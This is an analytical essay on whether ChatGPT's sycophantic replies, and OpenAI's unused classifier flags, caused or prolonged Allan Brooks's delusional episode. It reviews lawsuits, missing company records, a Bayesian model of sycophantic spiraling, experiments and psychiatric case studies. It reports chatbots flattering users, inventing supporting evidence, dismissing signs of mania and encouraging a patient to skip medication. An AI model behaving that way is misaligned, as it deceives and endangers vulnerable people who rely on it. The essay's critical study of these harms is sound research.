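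OpenAI closed Van Rootselaar's account in the Tumbler Ridge case within weeks of the end of Brooks's conversation, so around that time it had some way to find dangerous conversations and act on them. This makes it harder for OpenAI to say that it could not monitor users in spring 2025. But the system looked for violence, and Brooks was not threatening anyone, which makes it more plausible that nobody had set up the same kind of monitoring for delusions.

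### Lawsuits that do not rely on flags

Eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as making unfounded claims that ChatGPT was safe. The states cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) also describes the suits as being about marketing and design.

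Bernard and Hendrix mention no classifier results in their account of the eight complaints, so classifier flags do not appear to be central to the complaints. That makes sense because a state can compare OpenAI's advertising with its product and with warnings from its staff to show that the company misled the public. Bernard and Hendrix report that the complaints draw on several whistleblowers to argue that OpenAI should have known about the dangers. Such testimony can be direct evidence of what people inside the company said to one another, which a transcript of ChatGPT's messages can't provide.

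### The records that would settle the question

The evidence that would distinguish the four states in Brooks's case is almost certainly in OpenAI's files. The table lists the records his lawyers would most want to see.

| Record | What it could show about Brooks's case |
|---|---|
| Deployment logs | Which classifiers ran on his messages in May 2025, and when |
| Alert and access logs | Whether the system sent anyone a result, and whether they opened it |
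| Threshold decisions | What score led to a review, who chose it, and which alternatives they rejected |
| Launch reviews | Whether anyone proposed screening for delusions before or after the April update, and how managers responded |
| Replies to Altman's March request | What his deputies learned about the strange emails, and what they recommended |

If the deployment logs showed that nothing was screening for delusions, and a launch review showed that managers had rejected a proposal to start, we could accurately say that OpenAI chose not to use detection. The managers' reasons would then matter a great deal, because worry about false accusations is very different from worry about losing users. If nobody had proposed screening, the company could have been careless, but it would not have made that choice. If an access log showed that an employee opened Brooks's conversation on 15 May, the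 case against OpenAI would be far more serious than anything now public.

The choice of an alert threshold can conceal a decision to leave some cases unread. For example, a team might know that a 50% threshold would produce 8,000 cases a week but set it at 90% because it has enough reviewers for only 1,000. The team would then know it was leaving thousands of potential cases unread, even though nobody had decided to ignore any particular user.

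Some of these records may no longer exist, because companies routinely delete logs. The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions* reports that Doe asked the court to make OpenAI preserve the full chat logs in her case. A missing alert log for May 2025 could mean that no alerts went out or that OpenAI had erased them on schedule. Brooks's lawyers would therefore also need the company's retention rules and an inventory of the systems running that month. Public documents can't replace that inventory. Doe's lawyers say OpenAI had never publicly disclosed the "Mass Casualty Weapons" classifier, and she learned of it only because her stalker forwarded his mail.

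## Whether the flagged replies caused harm

OpenAI's records could show who saw Brooks's conversation and what they decided, but not whether ChatGPT's replies harmed him. People who treat the flags as proof of harm usually have one of two claims in mind:

1. ChatGPT's sycophantic replies caused Brooks's delusion or made it worse.
2. If OpenAI had detected the episode and responded, Brooks would have avoided most of the harm.

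### What each claim compares

Both claims compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The first claim is true if asking a less agreeable chatbot the same questions would have left Brooks with no delusion, or a shorter or milder one.

Under the second claim, ChatGPT's replies would have been the same until the day of an alarm, which would have been followed by a response such as a break reminder or a switch to a more skeptical model. Whether the claim is true depends on what Brooks would have done next.

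The replies could have caused Brooks's delusion even if detecting it would have changed nothing. Suppose ChatGPT's praise convinced him that he had made a great discovery, and an alarm on the fourth day triggered a break reminder, but he closed it and kept typing.

Detection could help a user even if the chatbot's replies did her no harm. A woman entering a manic episode, for example, might come to believe she has a mission whatever her chatbot writes, but an alarm could still persuade her to call her doctor.

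### Why flags support neither claim

High flag rates and harm can occur together even if the replies had no effect.

Flagged replies and illness may go together because the illness produces the flags. Suppose a chatbot agrees with 85% of a man's messages, and each agreement is flagged. When he is well, he sends 20 messages a day and gets 17 flagged replies. As he enters mania, he sends 400 a day and gets 340, a twentyfold increase caused by his illness. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review, cites a finding by Moore and colleagues that chatbot replies endorsing delusions go with longer conversations. That finding has the same problem, because people with stronger delusions may talk for longer.

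Another possibility is confounding, in which something else causes both the chatbot use and the symptoms. A new father who sleeps three hours a night may become elated and suspicious from lack of sleep, and may also talk to a chatbot at night because nobody else is awake. The viewpoint article *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* notes that compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people may all come before a marked breakdown.

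Sleep loss can also be part of how a chatbot causes harm, rather than a rival explanation. If a chatbot's praise keeps someone up all night and the lack of sleep brings on mania, the chatbot has contributed to the mania. Adjusting for sleep would then remove part of the effect a researcher wanted to measure. Brooks reportedly went without sleep to keep talking, so his case fits this pattern better than the new father's does.

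The last problem is selection. Suppose a chatbot agrees constantly with 85% of its heavy users, and one heavy user in 1,000 becomes delusional however it replies. Someone who read only the transcripts of 100 delusional users would find constant agreement in about 85 of them, even though the agreement had harmed nobody.

Selection also limits *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), an analysis of 185 reports of harm. Chatbots validated the delusions in almost half of the cases, and grandiose delusions were 1.7 times as common as paranoid ones. The researchers think this ratio might reflect sycophancy, but they warn that people in an acute episode may not recognize or report their delusions. If people with paranoid beliefs are less willing to fill in a form about them, the same ratio could appear without any sycophancy.

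Another weakness of flags as evidence for the second claim is that the transcript doesn't show how Brooks would have reacted to an intervention, because nobody intervened in his conversation.

### How agreement could mislead a careful reasoner

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a mathematical model of the first claim. Their simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, meaning that she always adjusts her beliefs to new evidence exactly as probability theory requires. She is unsure about one yes-or-no fact, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the model they are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

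1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot draws two pieces of evidence, such as the day's headlines. Each one points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. An impartial chatbot picks at random and reports it honestly. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, and invents it if necessary.
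4. The user updates her belief on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

A number called π sets how often the chatbot is sycophantic, from 0 (never) to 1 (always).

Suppose the user starts at 50% and says that she thinks vaccines are dangerous. The sycophantic chatbot tells her about a child's severe allergic reaction. She reasons that such a report has a 3/5 chance of appearing if vaccines are dangerous and a 2/5 chance if they are safe, so her new belief is:

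P(dangerous | report) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6

She is now more likely to voice the same fear in the next round. A second report like the first raises her confidence in the false belief to 69%. Each such report multiplies the odds by 1.5, so her confidence passes 99% once she has received 12 more reports for the false belief than against it. Her arithmetic is correct, and her only error is to treat the reports as independent of what she said.

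For each value of π, Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. The rate was already significantly higher at π = 0.1, and when the chatbot was always sycophantic, half of the users became that sure of the falsehood. The other half became just as sure of the truth, because the chatbot supported whichever opinion they voiced.

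The model also included a chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled fewer people at every level than the chatbot that tailored its replies, so within the model, tailoring does harm beyond that of false information alone.

Making the chatbot truthful reduced the spirals but did not end them, because it could still choose which true evidence to report. With two pieces of evidence to choose from, at least one points the wrong way 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), whereas an impartial chatbot would report evidence that points the wrong way only 40% of the time.

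Warning users also helped. Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and estimated how much, spiraled far less often, though still more often than the impartial baseline when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above 0.5, the flattery became easy to spot. Chandra and colleagues point out that Brooks himself came to suspect sycophancy and carried on.

The model shows that sycophancy can make someone who is neither ill nor careless certain of something false. This is valuable because it removes one easy objection to the first claim. But the result depends on the strong assumptions that the user learns about the question only from the chatbot and never gets tired, frightened or elated. The first assumption does not fit Brooks, who had a family who could disagree with him.

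She also starts by giving the false belief a 50% chance of being true, which is high for an amateur's claim to have found a world-changing formula. If she started at one chance in 1,000, she would need 29 net confirming reports to reach 99%, and at first she would seldom voice the belief. Chandra and colleagues found that a higher starting belief in the truth lowers all the rates of spiraling but doesn't change the pattern.

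Using Adler's flag rate of about 85% as the value of π for Brooks's ChatGPT would also be a mistake, because even an impartial chatbot often agrees with its user. In the model, 60% of an impartial chatbot's reports support the user when the user's belief is true.

### Experiments on agreement and certainty

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested a similar mechanism on 557 people. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three were even. In each of three rounds, they stated a guess, rated their confidence and received another sequence from GPT-5.1. Someone who guesses "increasing by two" and then sees 8-10-12 will feel that the guess was confirmed, although the sequence fits the real rule equally well.

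| What the chatbot did | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Showed random even numbers | 29.5% |
| Showed sequences that contradicted the guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| Showed sequences that fitted the guess | 8.4% |
| Behaved as it normally does | 5.9% |

The ordinary chatbot was about as unhelpful as one told to confirm every guess, and Batista and Griffiths report that it inflated people's confidence to a similar degree. This is good evidence that fitting replies to people's guesses can keep them from finding the truth. The evidence for the effect on confidence is weaker, because 16.1% of the random-numbers group left without giving a final rating, compared with 1.8% of the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. The session also took only about five minutes, and participants had no reason to care about the rule.

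In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 participants for three weeks, as long as Brooks's episode lasted. Participants either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used none. Those with the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than those with the challenging one, but not significantly more than those with the neutral one. Their certainty also stayed level or fell slightly over the three weeks, so there was no sign of a spiral.

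The flattery group was somewhat less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but spent no less time with other people. This is weak evidence that flattery isolates people. The researchers erased the chat history after every session, which would have prevented the kind of build-up Brooks experienced.

The choice of comparison also matters in the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, where the ordinary chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together than having no chat did. When the researchers made the chatbot much more sycophantic, the choices no longer differed significantly from those of people who had no chat. Sycophancy therefore did some harm compared with the ordinary chatbot, but it left people no more polarized than having no chat.

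The claim that Brooks would have been better off with a less agreeable ChatGPT is therefore different from the claim that he would have been better off without ChatGPT. In the experiment, useful information made up for the flattery. But ChatGPT gave Brooks false information about a false formula, so he had much less to gain.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

The randomised trial by Phang and colleagues also tested whether the chatbot's personality affected its users. Of the 2,539 people they recruited, 981 completed all 28 days. Participants used ChatGPT by text, by voice with an engaging personality, or by voice with a more distant, professional one. Within each version, some discussed personal topics, some practical ones and some topics of their own choice, making nine groups. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

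In this trial, the classifiers flagged the engaging voice's replies more often than the neutral voice's, but flags on the users' messages did not follow the same pattern. The researchers did not find "significant evidence that user behavior changes" with the chatbot's personality.

That should make anyone hesitate before inferring harm from flags. But the trial could easily have missed harm like Brooks's:

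- None of the main questionnaires measured delusions, and an engaging voice isn't necessarily one that endorses false beliefs.
- If 0.07% of participants had shown signs of psychosis or mania, as OpenAI estimates for its users in a given week, the expected number among 981 people would be 0.7. To have a good chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, the researchers would have needed about 34,000 people in each of two groups.
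- The required use came to 140 minutes in total, while Brooks spent 300 hours with ChatGPT, or almost 130 times as long.
- About 61% of recruits did not complete the study, and anyone who became seriously unwell could have been among them.

The trial also had no group without a chatbot. The heaviest users ended the month more dependent on ChatGPT and less sociable, but participants chose how much to use it beyond the minimum. People who were less sociable at the start tended to use it more (a correlation of −0.09), and people who used it more tended to become less sociable (−0.217). Although the trial was randomised, the researchers did not randomise hours of use, so heavy use could be a cause of these problems, a sign of them, or both.

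### Health records and chat logs

Researchers can't ethically try to induce a delusion, so evidence about psychosis itself comes from patients and from people who have already come to harm. In the Vanderbilt study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients and found 28 whose chatbot use had worsened their psychosis. They sorted the 28 by the part the chatbot seemed to have played.

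In 18 cases the chatbot amplified symptoms that the patient already had, and in six it became the subject of the delusion. It seemed to bring on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases, and Brooks would probably belong to that group. One case fitted no category. Most of the 28 patients had been in psychiatric care before, and 25 had taken psychiatric medication.

Bergson and colleagues found that 24 of the cases dated from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. That period makes up a little more than half of the study, so it contains more of the cases than would be expected by chance. But chatbot use was also growing quickly, and doctors may have started asking about it. The researchers state that their design cannot establish causation. They also relied on doctors' notes to sort the cases, and a note that a chatbot made a patient worse is already a causal judgment.

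Aarhus University's *New research* reports that a Danish team searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness and found several whose chatbot use appeared to have had harmful effects, mainly worsened delusions. Such searches show that clinicians see the problem, but they can't show how the same patients would have fared without a chatbot.

Many psychiatrists think chatbots are more likely to worsen psychosis than to create it. Researchers at Columbia University say they have no reason to think that chatbot use alone can cause psychosis, and suspect that the reported cases involved people already close to serious illness (Columbia Magazine's *Your Chatbot Is a Terrible Therapist. Here’s Why* (2026)). Morrin's review, as quoted in Mint's *The dangers of sycophantic AI*, leaves open whether psychosis can arise from chatbot use without an existing vulnerability. The literature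 review *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that the case reports cannot establish even that chatbots make psychosis worse.

The Columbia view is reasonable but hard to test. If a breakdown counts as proof of a hidden vulnerability, no patient could be evidence against the view. And a person who was close to illness might have stayed well if a chatbot had not encouraged them.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) addressed reverse causation in *The Dynamics of Delusion*. They used essentially the same 19 people's logs as Moore and colleagues, with a language model's label for whether each message endorsed a delusion. They compared two statistical models of these data. In one, the user's delusions influence the chatbot, but the chatbot does not influence the user. In the other, the influence runs both ways.

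The two-way model fitted far better, with a test statistic of 2,988, when anything above about 8 would have been significant. Users influenced the chatbot strongly but briefly, while the chatbot's influence on users was weaker at first but lasted longer. The strongest influence was the chatbot's effect on its own later messages. On average, its earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds of another from the chatbot and raised the odds of one from the user by a factor of about 1.5.

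This is the best evidence so far against the idea that chatbots merely echo people who would have become just as delusional anyway, but it is not proof, because one thing can help predict another without causing it. For example, a user might hint that something enormous is happening to him, in words too vague to be labeled a delusion. If the chatbot then states the belief outright and the user agrees, the model's estimate of the chatbot's influence will include an idea that was already forming. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured factors could affect the result, and that all 19 people had come to harm.

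### Causation in a single case

To judge whether something made a patient ill, clinicians look at the timing, the patient's history, what happens when the exposure stops or resumes, and other possible causes. Case reports on chatbots show how hard these factors are to separate.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. ChatGPT told him he might be "at the frontier of human consciousness" and played down the possibility that he was manic. An agreement classifier would presumably have flagged many of its replies. But his symptoms followed heavy use of psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and he had slept about five hours in six nights. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause and call the chatbot's contribution speculative.

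Even if the chatbot did not cause his illness, it may still have harmed him by delaying his recovery. He refused an antipsychotic in the emergency department and said that the chatbot's advice had influenced him.

He improved after the hospital barred him from using ChatGPT, but he also got sleep, medication and psychological treatment. The cause of a relapse can be just as unclear. PsyPost describes a woman who recovered from a delusion about her brother and relapsed three months later, after she had started using her chatbot again. She had also lost sleep because of travel and resumed her ADHD medication.

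Civil courts ask a similar question but require less certainty. A plaintiff generally has to show that, more likely than not, the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. In California, where Brooks is suing, jurors usually decide whether the conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, though not necessarily the only one. A defendant can point to earlier causes, as OpenAI has done in the Raine case, but a person's existing vulnerability does not by itself excuse a defendant who made it worse.

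Statistics could help a court if the right ones existed. If an exposure multiplies the risk of an illness by R, then the share of exposed patients who would otherwise have stayed well is roughly:

(R − 1) / R

If weeks of sycophantic conversation raised the risk of a delusion from one in 1,000 to three in 1,000, two thirds of the delusions among people who had such conversations would be due to the chatbot, and it would more likely than not have caused any particular patient's delusion. If the risk rose only to 1.5 in 1,000, the share would be one third. None of the studies described here estimates the relative increase in risk from conversations like Brooks's.

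### What the evidence suggests about Brooks

According to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of the New York Times report, the episode began with an innocuous question. Brooks wrote about 90,000 words in all, and ChatGPT wrote more than a million. The formula and its supposed powers took shape during the conversation, so ChatGPT very likely influenced what he believed. Its influence on whether he became ill at all is less certain.

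He had no earlier mental illness, which points the same way, but a first episode of mania can start in middle age. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who reviewed parts of the conversation, thought he showed signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. The therapist he began seeing in July does not consider him psychotic or delusional. Both may be right, because the therapist met him after he had recovered. To rule out other causes, a clinician would also want to know about his family history, any drug use, and how he was sleeping before the first session.

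The most interesting evidence is that he recovered with Gemini's help. Fixed delusions usually resist contrary evidence, but he gave up his belief in response to another chatbot's opinion, so it probably depended a good deal on what chatbots were telling him. Chandra and colleagues' simulated user is in a similar position, though her confidence depends entirely on the replies she receives.

Brooks was already starting to doubt ChatGPT when he consulted Gemini, so asking for a second opinion may have been a sign of recovery as well as a cause of it. A few days earlier, his brother had suggested that he was manic, but that had not ended the episode. If ChatGPT's assurance that he wasn't manic helped him dismiss his brother's suggestion, that one reply may have done more harm than hundreds of compliments.

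ChatGPT's replies seem more likely than not to have strengthened and prolonged the delusion. It is much harder to say whether they caused it. Both judgments depend mainly on the content of the replies, the order of events and how the episode ended, and very little on the flags.

### Whether an intervention would have worked

Gemini's success is also the best evidence for the second claim in Brooks's case. A skeptical reply from a chatbot persuaded him after about three weeks, when he had begun to have doubts, but the same reply might not have worked on the fifth day, before he had any. He might have argued with it or gone back to a model that agreed with him.

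Mehta and colleagues' results are somewhat encouraging. If a chatbot's own earlier messages are the main thing sustaining a delusion, starting a new conversation without them could help, as Adler recommended. But Mehta and colleagues did not study what happens when a chatbot refuses or corrects a user, and they note that contradicting a delusion is often ineffective.

Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, report some success with a gentler approach to treating a 19-year-old whose chatbot, "Noah", had encouraged him to skip his antipsychotic medication. They talked with him about the concrete harm Noah's advice had done rather than debating whether Noah was right. With his agreement, they had him delete the chat history, turn off the chatbot's memory and use it only for short, supervised tasks. His delusions became less intense over about three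 months, but the clinicians had also switched him to long-acting injections of the medication, which could account for much of the improvement.

Most of the safeguards OpenAI has added since 2025 lack evidence about their effect on users. The company has published figures on how much its models' replies have improved, but to know whether the better replies help, someone has to measure what happens to the people who receive them.

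OpenAI could do this without exposing anyone to extra sycophancy. It could ask users in advance to consent to safety research, then randomly assign those whose conversations are flagged to one of two safeguards, such as a break reminder or a switch to a more skeptical model. If 20% of the first group and 15% of the second were still expressing delusions a week later, about 900 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.
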